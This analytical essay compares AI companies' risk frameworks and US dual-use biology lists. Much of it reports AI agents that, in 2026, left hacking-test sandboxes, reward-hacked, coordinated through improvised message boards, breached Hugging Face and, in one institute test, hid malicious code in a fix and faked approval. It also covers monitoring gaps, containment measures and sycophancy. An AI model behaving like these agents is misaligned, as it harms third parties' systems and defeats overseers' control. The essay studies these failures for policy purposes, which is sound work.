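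The reply is correct about what the documents say. OpenAI did not break a promise in its Preparedness Framework when it released the April update. But the reply also depends on the other policies working, and in these cases they did not catch the problem before release. The Model Spec discouraged sycophancy, but OpenAI had no test for it and overrode the testers who sensed that something was wrong. OpenAI did test for suicide and self-harm, but it publicly acknowledged the weakness in long conversations only after GPT-4o had been in use for more than a year. xAI's acceptable use policy already prohibited users from creating pornographic depictions of real people or sexualising children, but Grok carried out many of their requests anyway.

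These examples show that one policy can cover a harm on paper while another omits it, with no one required to stop a release because of that harm. They don't establish how often such policies fail. The public will probably never hear about a bad model that an ordinary safety test stops, so the known cases are mostly failures.

OpenAI wrote in its account of the April update that its process for reviewing general model behaviour had been "less robust and formalized" than the one for tracked risks, which suggests that listed risks do get more careful treatment. Sycophancy would still have fit the list poorly, because OpenAI's thresholds measure what a model can do. Flattery is a tendency, and a fairly weak model can be as flattering as a strong one. A useful threshold would have to limit something other than capability, such as how often a model encourages a delusion in a standard set of conversations.

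### What OpenAI added to its tests

After withdrawing the update, OpenAI began adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process. It also promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's judgment and the user figures look good. Under that rule, testers' impression that the April model was slightly off could have been enough to stop its release. OpenAI also planned to let some volunteers try certain models before general release.

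In October 2025 it added emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental-health emergencies, such as psychosis and mania, to the standard safety tests for future models. Suicide and self-harm were already among them. The company compared an updated GPT-5, the successor to GPT-4o, with the version it had released in August:

| Area | August version: acceptable replies | October version: acceptable replies |
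|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and related conditions | 27% | 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% |

The August scores are lowest in the two areas that had not been part of the standard tests. That fits the idea that a company improves what it measures, although the three sets of conversations may not be equally difficult. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that the company deliberately built the new tests around cases its existing models handled poorly, so the low scores do not mean that GPT-5 gave bad answers to most distressed people. A model can also improve on a test without improving as much in real use. Still, OpenAI estimates that 65% to 80% fewer replies in real conversations fell short of its standards, which is encouraging.

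None of this made mental health a Tracked Category or gave it a threshold in the Preparedness Framework. The new tests also have to work on conversations unlike the ones OpenAI used to build them. One of the suits filed in October 2026 concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died by suicide that April, six months after OpenAI announced the improvements. His family alleges that ChatGPT drew him, unprompted, into discussions of Stoic philosophy that convinced him life was suffering, and that it did not end the conversation when he later expressed suicidal thoughts. If that is right, the harm began well before he gave the explicit signs that suicide tests are designed to detect.

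## The 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face security incident

OpenAI has listed cybersecurity as a threat category since 2023. In July 2026, while the company was testing how well its models could hack, some of them left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had identified the danger and was measuring it, but its safeguards did not cover the route the models took.

### How a hacking test became a real attack

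The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks in which a model must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI wanted to see the models' full ability, so it left off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests and made the models less likely to refuse. It ran the test in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no direct internet access. A research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release carried out most of the breach, and GPT-5.6 Sol did the rest.

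Some of the tasks may have no solution. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had solved 198 of them, and that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed during the incident. An agent is a model that works through many steps by itself, using software tools. OpenAI had set the agents up to work separately, but they began leaving notes for each other on a shared internal service. Some found a way onto the internet, guessed that Hugging Face might hold the solutions, and went to get them. This is an extreme case of reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by a method its developers did not intend.

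Training may have encouraged this. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the prototype and found that agents had increasingly probed the systems around them, and that the training had reinforced this behavior. The break-in did not improve the agents' scores. Many already had the right answer but had read online that the test also checked how a model found it. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this.

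The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report and from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet from the test environment |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into the systems that run Hugging Face's live service |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the breach without knowing which model was behind it |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask about its own data |
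| 19 July | A security alert led OpenAI to unusual activity in its research network |
| 20 July | OpenAI found evidence linking that activity to the breach and told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly disclosed its part |

Hugging Face had thus found and stopped the attack before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible.

### What the agents reached

The agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and took full control of at least one. They obtained passwords and other credentials, saw a limited amount of internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. Agents using GPT-5.6 Sol also copied some private test data into a public dataset.

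Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on its platform. It analysed more than 17,000 logged events to work out what had happened, replaced the affected credentials, rebuilt the compromised machines and reported the attack to law enforcement. When it published its disclosure, it was still checking whether the agents had reached any customer or partner data.

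OpenAI's agents also gained administrator access to part of the company's own cloud infrastructure and could read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data. In an update to its first post on the incident, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the agents also used accounts on four other services.

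The known harm is exposed data and a lot of repair work, which is far below the Preparedness Framework's threshold for severe harm. But many developers download models from Hugging Face, so a malicious intruder with the same access might have done much more damage. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot".

### Why listing cybersecurity did not prevent it

When a company names a danger, it commits to measuring it. To protect against the ways the harm could happen, the company also has to work out who or what could cause it and at what stage of a model's life, then add a safeguard at that stage. OpenAI had done this fairly thoroughly for customers who might misuse a released model, but much less so for its own tests.

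Under version 2 of the framework, OpenAI requires safeguards during development only at the Critical threshold, and it had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High for cybersecurity. OpenAI can't have rated the prototype as Critical in July, because Astra was the first model to receive that rating, in September. Since OpenAI did not plan to release the prototype, the requirement to add safeguards before release might never have applied to it.

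A model can meet the Critical threshold by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. The prototype's agents arguably came close to that at Hugging Face. But OpenAI uses tests like ExploitGym to decide which safeguards a model needs, and safeguards that depend on the results come too late to protect anyone from the test itself. A hacking test without the usual filters may be the most dangerous thing a model does before release.

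Monitoring could have filled this gap. OpenAI already had software that checked models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but used it mainly on internal use of its best models and on frontier training runs, which it considered the riskiest work. It did not monitor every run in which a model used tools, and it left out the July tests. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, explained that OpenAI had underestimated what the prototype could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

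OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The estimate is plausible, but OpenAI made it after learning what to look for, and an alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it.

The other weak point was that the safeguards relied on somebody asking for the attack. Filters and refusals act on harmful requests, but OpenAI's staff had set a legitimate task and nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Safeguards also hindered Hugging Face when it tried to analyse the attack with commercial frontier models. The providers' safeguards couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker and blocked the analysis, so Hugging Face had to use GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own computers.

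OpenAI had anticipated part of the escape route but misjudged how strong the sandbox's restrictions had to be. It designed the sandbox partly to prevent uncontrolled network activity, and set the restrictions according to what its technical report calls its "understanding of the threat at the time".

### The warnings before July

In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and found cases of internet access that OpenAI had not allowed. On 27 June, a security tool detected suspicious activity, and responders traced it to a hacking test. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

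A week later, the agents' activity caused the shared service to fail. Security staff found that agents had gained administrator control of it, so they took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the routes they knew about. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and by the next day the agents had built a new message board.

The staff had repaired what they recognised as a security fault, but the agents still tended to cheat and to cooperate without permission. The leaders of the response did not yet understand how much the messages mattered. OpenAI concludes in its technical report that such behaviour does not always fit "traditional safety or security incident categories". A company's categories can therefore affect who deals with a warning, as well as which tests the company runs.

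Other developers had comparable problems. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that a review at Anthropic found three incidents in which Claude models reached the internet during hacking tests and gained unauthorised access. Meta also said that its models had hacked real systems during testing, Axios reports. OpenAI later disclosed that a configuration mistake had given its models internet access during a test by the security firm Irregular, and that the name of the fictional target happened to match a real web domain. The danger again came from the test itself, though this case began with a human error rather than an escape.

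### How OpenAI responded

OpenAI first paused work in its research clusters that could have let frontier models run code or reach the internet. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the prototype. It later paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and in late August it was still holding back its largest planned run. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI had never before paused any of its development over safety. The company said it took the new measures partly because of the breach and partly because it had concluded that Astra might be Critical.

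OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning and tests that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounts for the roughly 20% overhead mentioned earlier. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging concerning activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. Under that rule, the on-call staff would have needed a better reason to let a test continue if the system had ranked the June activity as serious.

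In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described a new offline environment for training and testing. OpenAI had used its strongest models to attack the barriers, and they found new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks. It is encouraging that OpenAI looked for such routes, but the results show how hard it is to close them all.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out safeguards for each stage of a model's life:

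| Stage | Main safeguards |
|---|---|
| Research | Contain models in sandboxes |
| Internal deployment | Test alignment and monitor behaviour closely |
| External deployment | Protect against misuse and misalignment at scale |

During research, OpenAI trains models without an internet connection and automatically stops the work if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet (日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026)). It can also halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. These measures address the July route directly, because they apply to models that OpenAI may never release.

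### Whether the list or the threat model failed

A critic of the list can argue that breaking into Hugging Face took more than cybersecurity skill. The agents also had to be willing to cheat and to keep going outside their task. No Tracked Category covers that willingness, and the nearest entries on OpenAI's lists, such as undermining safeguards, are only Research Categories.

Some security experts do not think the models misbehaved. *The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face* quotes and disputes a remark by Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's security chief, that the model "was doing what it was asked". The agents' own reasoning makes his claim hard to accept. One agent noted that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and then continued, while others saw what was happening and refused to join in.

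OpenAI also found that giving agents the instructions and software setup it uses for ChatGPT could make them more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. A threshold based on ability could miss this kind of change in how a model tends to behave, as with the flattery in the GPT-4o update.

Another category would not necessarily have stopped the breach. OpenAI had named loss of control in its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, two months earlier, but the July tests still had no monitor.

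The better explanation is that OpenAI had the right category but too narrow a threat model. The Hugging Face incident was a cyberattack in the ordinary sense, and OpenAI was already measuring the relevant ability. In August, acting under the same category, OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, although the July breach had already made everyone more alert. Nearly all the changes OpenAI has described concern containment, monitoring, training and incident response. They extend protection to the company's own tests and unreleased models without adding a category.

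The timing of safeguards needed to change along with the threat model, because some safeguards have to be in place before a test can show whether a model is dangerous. OpenAI seems to have accepted this. In September, it wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. That rule would apply whether or not the model had crossed a threshold in a listed category.

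Lawmakers can leave the same kind of gap. On 23 July, two members of the US Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act and cited the Hugging Face breach as an example of the danger. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill would require developers to report a short list of events, including a "loss-of-control scenario", but only when they occur outside structured testing. The breach began inside a structured test, so a developer might not have to report a similar one. The draft is dated 13 July, before anyone had publicly disclosed the attack. Congress could close the gap by removing the exception for tests.

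## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the case for a short list

OpenAI had already listed cybersecurity as a threat category when its agents broke into Hugging Face, so naming a danger achieves little unless a company also studies it closely. Anthropic similarly defends its short list by saying it would rather examine a few catastrophic threats thoroughly than many superficially.

Anthropic writes that version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since 8 July 2026, is "not designed to be comprehensive". The phrase mainly concerns legal duties, which Anthropic handles in other documents, but the company also doesn't try to list every threat in the policy. It uses "catastrophic" in the ordinary sense, for dangers such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, rather than for a number of deaths set by law.

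### The four thresholds

| Threat | A model crosses the threshold if | What Anthropic promises to do |
|---|---|---|
| Non-novel chemical or biological weapons | It can significantly help people with a basic technical background to obtain and use a weapon with catastrophic potential | Maintain or improve its current filters, access controls and security |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | It can replace the rare specialist whom a well-funded team would need to create a weapon as harmful as COVID-19 or worse | Protect the most likely routes at least as strongly, and advise policymakers on detecting them |
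| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | People rely on it so heavily that it could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe more likely | Report on its abilities, tendencies, monitoring and risk |
| Automated research and development | It could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or AI has probably doubled the pace of AI progress | Pursue ambitious security research, and log and analyse all critical development work |

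Anthropic also recommends what the whole industry should do at each threshold, which is usually to make a strong argument that catastrophe will not become significantly more likely. It does not promise to meet that standard alone. Until February 2026, the policy implied that Anthropic would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company dropped this commitment because less careful competitors might overtake it. Anthropic therefore studies and reports on the threats it lists and applies some fixed safeguards, but it makes no general promise to pause.

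Much now depends on the Risk Reports that Anthropic must publish every three to six months. In each one, Anthropic must explain how it chose which threats to cover, what its tests found and how much risk remains after safeguards.

### How Anthropic chose the four

An appendix to the first of these documents, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), covers the selection criteria. Anthropic looks first for threats that are both likely and potentially very damaging. One way to compare threats is by expected damage, the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. For example, a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing ten million people has an expected toll of 10,000 deaths, so it would outrank the certain loss of 2,000 lives. Anthropic sometimes makes rough estimates of this kind and sometimes reasons informally.

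Anthropic also asks whether AI clearly adds to the danger and whether the scenario is believable given history. If a type of attack has been rare or fairly harmless, Anthropic gives it lower priority unless there is a specific reason to expect AI to change that. It gives higher priority to threats that come with little early warning, and to those where preparing would also help it prepare for other threats.

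Anthropic included sabotage on the list even though its harm is indirect. A model that quietly altered the results of safety research would not immediately kill anyone. But Anthropic reasons that if sabotage made a global catastrophe 50% more likely than before, its expected harm would be about half that of the catastrophe.

Anthropic weighs its criteria against each other, whereas OpenAI requires a risk to pass all five of its tests. Weighing makes it easier to include a grave danger that is hard to measure. For example, Anthropic lists its novel-weapons threat despite calling it "inherently uncertain". But weighing also makes the choice harder to check. The appendix mentions research on child safety, suicide, political bias, jobs and cyberattacks, but Anthropic gives no damage estimates for these and does not explain which criteria they failed. Without that information, readers who understand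 the method still can't reproduce the ranking.

### What a short list gains and costs

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, also argues for covering only selected risks. Its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) says frameworks are most useful for risks with four features. These closely match OpenAI's tests, except that the risk need not be measurable. The forum is defending policies its members wrote, but its arguments still deserve an answer.

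One reason for a short list is that expert time is limited. Few people can judge whether a model's advice would really help someone grow a pathogen, and a company that spread its experts over fifty dangers would probably examine each one badly. Anthropic adds that safeguards for one threat often partly work for others. Protecting a model from theft, for example, reduces the risk of any misuse the thief might intend.

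A company can make mistakes even when it has only four threats to manage. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how Anthropic left contractors' conversations unfiltered from May 2025 to April 2026. The setting that disabled the filters also disabled the record of what they would have flagged. Anthropic later searched the saved conversations and found no evidence of concerning misuse. A defender of the short list can fairly argue that the company would make more such mistakes if it had to manage forty threats.

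The drawback of a short list is that safeguards built for the listed dangers help least with the dangers that least resemble them. A filter trained to detect requests about pathogens won't detect a request for help breaking into a bank. Anthropic needs a different filter for that, and staff with time to build it.

A short list also makes it easier to write thresholds a company can test. These thresholds are most useful when the company agrees on them before it has a finished model it wants to sell.

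Anthropic's experience suggests that even a few good thresholds are hard to write. It revised its automated research threshold in April and again in July, and acknowledged that the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize". If AI tools doubled the speed of research while a chip shortage halved it, overall progress would look normal, so under the July wording it would not count as a dramatic acceleration, however much of the work AI was doing. The tests are a problem too. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) reports that Anthropic was less confident in August about the risks of an unreleased model because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in ability.

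Defining a threat precisely can also narrow it. Anthropic worries about rapid research in energy, robotics and weapons as well as AI, but for now it tests only AI research, partly because that is easier to assess. In May it rewrote the novel-weapons threshold to focus on models that can replace scarce experts. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, finds this a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering only that one.

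The gain in accountability is easier to see. In its February Risk Report, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as very low. METR reviewed that section with access to some non-public material, and its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported the rating. METR could make this specific criticism because Anthropic had published a rating and an argument for it. The policy also requires Anthropic to report notable lapses in its safeguards, and Anthropic disclosed the unfiltered conversations in its August Risk Report.

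An unlisted threat has no rating to dispute, and scrutiny of the listed threats is also limited. Anthropic must obtain a full external review only if a model can automate AI research and the public report omits important information, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, requests one. Mowshowitz notes that the Trust did not request one in August.

The forum's remaining argument is that developers know little about disasters that have never happened and have to avoid becoming "overly speculative". This is a good reason to exclude vague fears, but it does not explain Anthropic's choices. The company lists novel biological weapons, for which the evidence is mostly theoretical, but omits cyberattacks, for which there are many real cases. The forum counts advanced cyber threats among three areas where developers are reaching consensus. Anthropic could correctly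 reply that many small attacks don't show that a catastrophic one is likely, but it has not made that argument in its policy.

### Routes that the sabotage analysis leaves out

The same selection problem arises within a single threat. Anthropic analyses eight pathways by which a misaligned model could do catastrophic harm, including deliberately poor safety research, hidden weaknesses in code, tampering with the training data of later models, and influence over government decisions.

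In February it acknowledged that there were "many other avenues" and that this area was not well understood. It claimed only that its eight pathways, together with others that share their risk factors and respond to the same safeguards, cover the vast majority of the risk. That is a sensible way to use a list, because safeguards designed for the listed pathways can also work against similar ones nobody thought of, although they don't help with different kinds of harm.

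By August, Anthropic was making the stronger claim that its threat modelling was sufficient and that naturally arising misalignment posed only a low risk through other pathways. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model in the Anthropic*, an explanation of the August analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, finds the argument unsatisfying. The argument is essentially that Anthropic tried hard to think of pathways and these were the ones it found. Searching carefully helps, but Anthropic can't tell from its own effort what share of the pathways it missed.

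Mowshowitz objects that success against the eight pathways would be little evidence of success against a ninth, because Anthropic designed its safeguards with those eight in mind. To find out how well the safeguards generalise, Anthropic would have to test them on pathways that their designers had not considered.

### Cyber risk without a threshold

Anthropic's policy never set a full threshold for cyberattacks. Williams and Freund point out that earlier versions only placed them under "active assessment", and that the February 2026 version removed even that without explanation. They suggest that Anthropic may now think these attacks are unlikely to be catastrophic. That would fit its criterion about history, since cyberattacks have been expensive but have not killed people on the scale of a pandemic.

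That view is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's June legislative proposal, which describes the harm from cyberattacks and the other risks it lists as "severe, difficult to reverse, and plausibly enabled by frontier AI systems". The proposal would require developers to publish an assessment of cyber risk at least every six months and regularly have an independent evaluator examine it. Anthropic's own policy requires neither for cyber risk, although the company has a separate compliance framework for its legal duties.

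In practice, Anthropic does a lot to counter hacking. Its September *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes real cases of misuse and tries to estimate how much Claude added to the speed, scale and depth of each attack. The company also tests models before release, and found that Mythos 5 was a significant advance in offensive hacking, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's commentary on that report. Anthropic therefore limited Mythos 5 to invited users in Project Glasswing, an effort to secure critical software, and released the same underlying model to the public with broader filters as Fable 5. It also intends to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days, because an attacker can divide a campaign into requests that look harmless individually.

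OpenAI, which does list cybersecurity, made a similar decision about Astra, initially limiting the model's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, as Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports. Listing the category does not seem to have made much difference to how cautiously the two companies released these models. But OpenAI had published the level at which it would act, so outsiders could have objected if it had ignored its own rule. Anthropic relied on its judgement, which could change under pressure from competitors.

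Anthropic handled its hacking tests less well. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the three break-ins by Claude models to a mistake in an outside firm's test environment, which left the models connected to the internet. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic noticed the break-ins only when it reviewed old tests after OpenAI's breach.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, then reported a separate incident. It had deliberately given Mythos 5 and other models internet access without their usual safeguards. In ten of 122 attempts at one challenge, the models acted against real targets. In the most serious case, an agent offered an open-source project a genuine bug fix with malicious code hidden in it, then used a second account to fake approval for it.

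Since the August Risk Report has no chapter on cyber risk, Anthropic treated the institute's findings as evidence about misalignment. It raised its rating for that threat from "very low" to "low", largely as a precaution. This supports the case for a short list, because a broad category covered a problem that had no category of its own. But the misalignment category applied only because the models had acted without permission. If a criminal used a model to shut down a hospital and the model followed its instructions, that would not be misalignment, and none of Anthropic's four ratings would need to change.

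Outsiders could check some of this, because Anthropic disclosed the three break-ins and the institute ran its own tests. But in a follow-up letter to Anthropic, the office of US Rep. Casar listed questions the company had not fully answered. They included which models and dates its review of 141,006 test runs covered, and whether it could confirm that there were no further incidents.

### The cryptography findings

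A discovery in mathematics can threaten computer security without a model breaking into any system. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two such discoveries. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other improved an attack on a simplified version of AES, a widely used encryption method. Neither affected systems in use, so Anthropic could publish its findings.

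*Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains that outsiders can easily check an attack like the one on HAWK by running the code and seeing whether it recovers secret keys. The AES result is harder to verify because, although a computer can check a proof, human experts still have to make sure that the theorem describes the right problem.

The findings announced on 5 December were more serious. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose. They wrote that the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US post-quantum standards. Both companies are moving their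 systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

From what is publicly known, this was responsible. Publishing the method could have helped attackers before other organisations had time to replace vulnerable systems. Anthropic also had a reason to look for such weaknesses even without a threshold, since finding them early gives defenders more time. Here too, the two companies acted alike, though only one lists cybersecurity.

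However, the public can check very little of it. The companies have not named the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods and exact discovery dates, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot tell how quickly the companies reported the flaws. The official warnings also differ in tone. Three US agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but a separate notice from one of them, the National Security Agency, described "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". Both could be true if the threat is serious but not immediate.

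The good reasons for keeping the mathematics secret for now don't justify publishing no rating for cyber risk. Anthropic already rates the danger from biological weapons without publishing instructions for making them, and its policy lets outside reviewers see passages that the public can't. The four threats are only the minimum a Risk Report must cover, so Anthropic could add a cyber chapter to the next one without changing its policy. Much of the work would already be done, because its staff test for these abilities and investigate attacks.

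## The US list of biology experiments of concern

US officials have argued about short lists in biology for more than twenty years, long enough to see how such a list works in practice. The lists are meant to identify dual-use research of concern (DURC), which is life-science research that others could readily misuse to cause serious harm. For example, a vaccine researcher may need to know which changes would help a virus spread, and a terrorist could use the same answer. Treaties can ban weapons by their purpose, but that test doesn't identify DURC because the researcher's purpose is good. In 2012 the government instead chose a list of 15 pathogens and toxins. It gave up lists of that kind in July 2026.

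### From seven experiments to fifteen agents

A committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, named seven kinds of "experiments of concern" in its 2004 report *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*. The committee did not tie them to particular microbes, and it expected the list to grow. It recommended that experts review such experiments before they went ahead. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* records similar calls from the World Health Organization and the American Medical Association, and three British funders adopted review procedures in 2005, but few of the people involved explained publicly how they made such assessments.

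A second committee called for a wider view in its 2006 report, *Globalization, Biosecurity, and the Future of the Life Sciences*. It urged the government to recognise the limits of any threat list based on specific agents, and recommended looking at the properties that make a pathogen or toxin dangerous and at how new technology could change them.

The government's own advisers were more concerned with keeping the scope small. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel the government created after the 2004 report, proposed an oversight system in 2007. According to the National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017), the board created the special category "of concern" to stress that only a few experiments should raise significant issues. A narrow category was sensible, since almost any knowledge about a disease might help somebody spread it.

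The government did little with this proposal until March 2012, during a public row over bird flu research. Two teams had altered the H5N1 virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. The board first recommended publishing their papers without some of the details, then voted to publish revised versions in full, with one vote split 12 to 6. The policy released shortly afterwards revived the board's proposal from five years earlier. Epstein (2025) notes in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that the policy did not directly address the bird flu dispute.

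The 2012 policy applied to federal agencies that fund research, and a 2014 policy added duties for universities and other institutions. Both policies listed seven effects that closely resemble the seven experiments from 2004.

| Kinds of experiment named in 2004 | Effects named in 2012 |
|---|---|
| Make a vaccine ineffective | Disrupt immunity or the effect of a vaccine |
| Make a microbe resist useful drugs; help it evade detection | Make an agent resist prevention or treatment, or evade detection |
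| Make a microbe more virulent | Increase an agent's harmful consequences |
| Help a microbe spread | Increase an agent's stability, transmissibility or ability to disseminate |
| Change which hosts a microbe can infect | Change which hosts an agent can infect |
| Help turn an agent into a weapon | No direct equivalent |
| No equivalent | Make a host population more susceptible |
| No equivalent | Recreate an extinct or eradicated agent from the list |

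The bigger change was a second condition, which required the work to use one of 15 agents, including anthrax, Ebola, plague, smallpox, botulinum toxin and highly pathogenic bird flu. So the government combined the 2004 committee's list of experiments with the kind of agent list that the 2006 committee had warned about.

### How requiring both conditions narrows coverage

A researcher had to ask whether a project used a listed agent and whether it could reasonably be expected to have one of the seven effects. If both answers were yes, reviewers decided whether the project met the full definition of DURC. If it did, the researcher, the institution and the funder agreed on a plan to reduce the risk, which might limit how the results were communicated. In an extreme case, the funder could refuse to fund the project.

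Suppose a research centre runs 200 projects on microbes. Ten use a listed agent, 20 could have one of the seven effects, and two meet both conditions.

| | Could have one of the seven effects | Not expected to |
|---|---|---|
| Uses one of the 15 agents | 2 projects: reviewed | 8 projects: not reviewed |
| Uses anything else | 18 projects: not reviewed | 172 projects: not reviewed |

If either condition were enough, the reviewers would have to look at 28 projects. Because the policy required both, they would look at two and miss 18 of the 20 projects that might make something more dangerous. The real proportions are unknown, but any rule that requires both conditions covers less than either condition would alone.

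Leaving out the eight projects in the top right is reasonable. A better test for anthrax does not make anthrax more dangerous, and separate rules already control who may keep it. The problem is the 18 projects in the bottom left. *Beyond biosecurity by taxonomic lists* (Millett, Alexanian and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of H2N2, a flu virus that has already caused a pandemic. Research to make it spread more easily would not have required the extra federal oversight, because H2N2 was not on the list.

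Slashdot's *US Asks Universities To Flag Risky Pathogen Experiments* (2014) carries a report that some observers objected to the list's omission of other risky agents, and that a White House official was open to a "broader discussion" about extending it. The US policy kept the same 15 agents for the next decade.

The government had also made new kinds of danger harder to flag. The advisory board's original duties included giving guidance on experiments that might "represent a novel category of dual-use research". A new charter removed that duty in April 2012, a few weeks after the list appeared. Individual scientists could still raise concerns about experiments outside the existing categories, but the board no longer had a standing duty to examine them.

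### Horsepox and the difference between scope and reach

In January 2018, virologists at the University of Alberta in Canada published their method for synthesising horsepox, a virus that no longer seems to circulate in nature. Tonix, an American drug company, paid for the work because it hoped to develop a safer smallpox vaccine. People worried less about horsepox itself than that the publication would help someone recreate smallpox, a close relative that killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* recommends using the case, along with the bird flu experiments, to train ethics committees.

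The US policy would not have applied to the Alberta work even if horsepox had been on its list. It covered research with US federal funding, or at institutions that received such funding, and the National Academies point out that US DURC policies do not apply abroad without a funding connection. The list was also too narrow to cover the experiment, since it included smallpox but not horsepox. The officials who wrote the policy had thought of experiments that recreate extinct viruses, but they applied that category only to the 15 listed agents.

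| | Horsepox not on the list | Horsepox on the list |
|---|---|---|
| US laboratory with federal money | No review | Review |
| Canadian laboratory with private money | No review | No review |

The real case is in the bottom left. Adding horsepox to the list would have moved the case one column to the right, but the experiment still would not have been reviewed under US policy. A review would also have required extending US rules to private research in Canada, which would not have been enough by itself either. An agency can add a name to a list fairly easily, but it needs new legal authority to regulate privately funded work at home and the cooperation of other governments to reach laboratories abroad.

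Horsepox is a fair example of a gap in the list, but it is weak evidence that a better list would have changed what happened. The committee had already warned in 2004 that a system of US oversight, though appropriate, would "ultimately afford little protection" unless other countries adopted it too.

### Mirror life and organisms that do not exist

Many molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves, but life on Earth mostly uses only one form of each. Mirror life would be an organism made from the opposite forms, which nobody has created. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had worked towards mirror cells, warned in the journal Science that mirror bacteria might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and spread with few natural enemies. They thought such bacteria were probably at least a decade away, and recommended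 that nobody try to create them unless strong evidence emerged that they would be safe.

No list of agents could have included mirror bacteria, because no such organism existed. The seven effects would also have fit poorly, since they describe changes to existing agents. A general description of dangerous results would have worked better, but only if it were broad enough. One that US officials adopted in 2017 covered pathogens likely to spread uncontrollably "in human populations", so it might not have covered mirror bacteria that multiplied in soil and infected people from there.

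The US government has since restricted mirror life research by name. Its *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for experiments that enhance the harmful consequences of a biological agent, and a footnote adds that this "includes creation of mirror organisms". Scientists disagree about such a ban, and no government had previously legislated to prohibit the research, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the policy.

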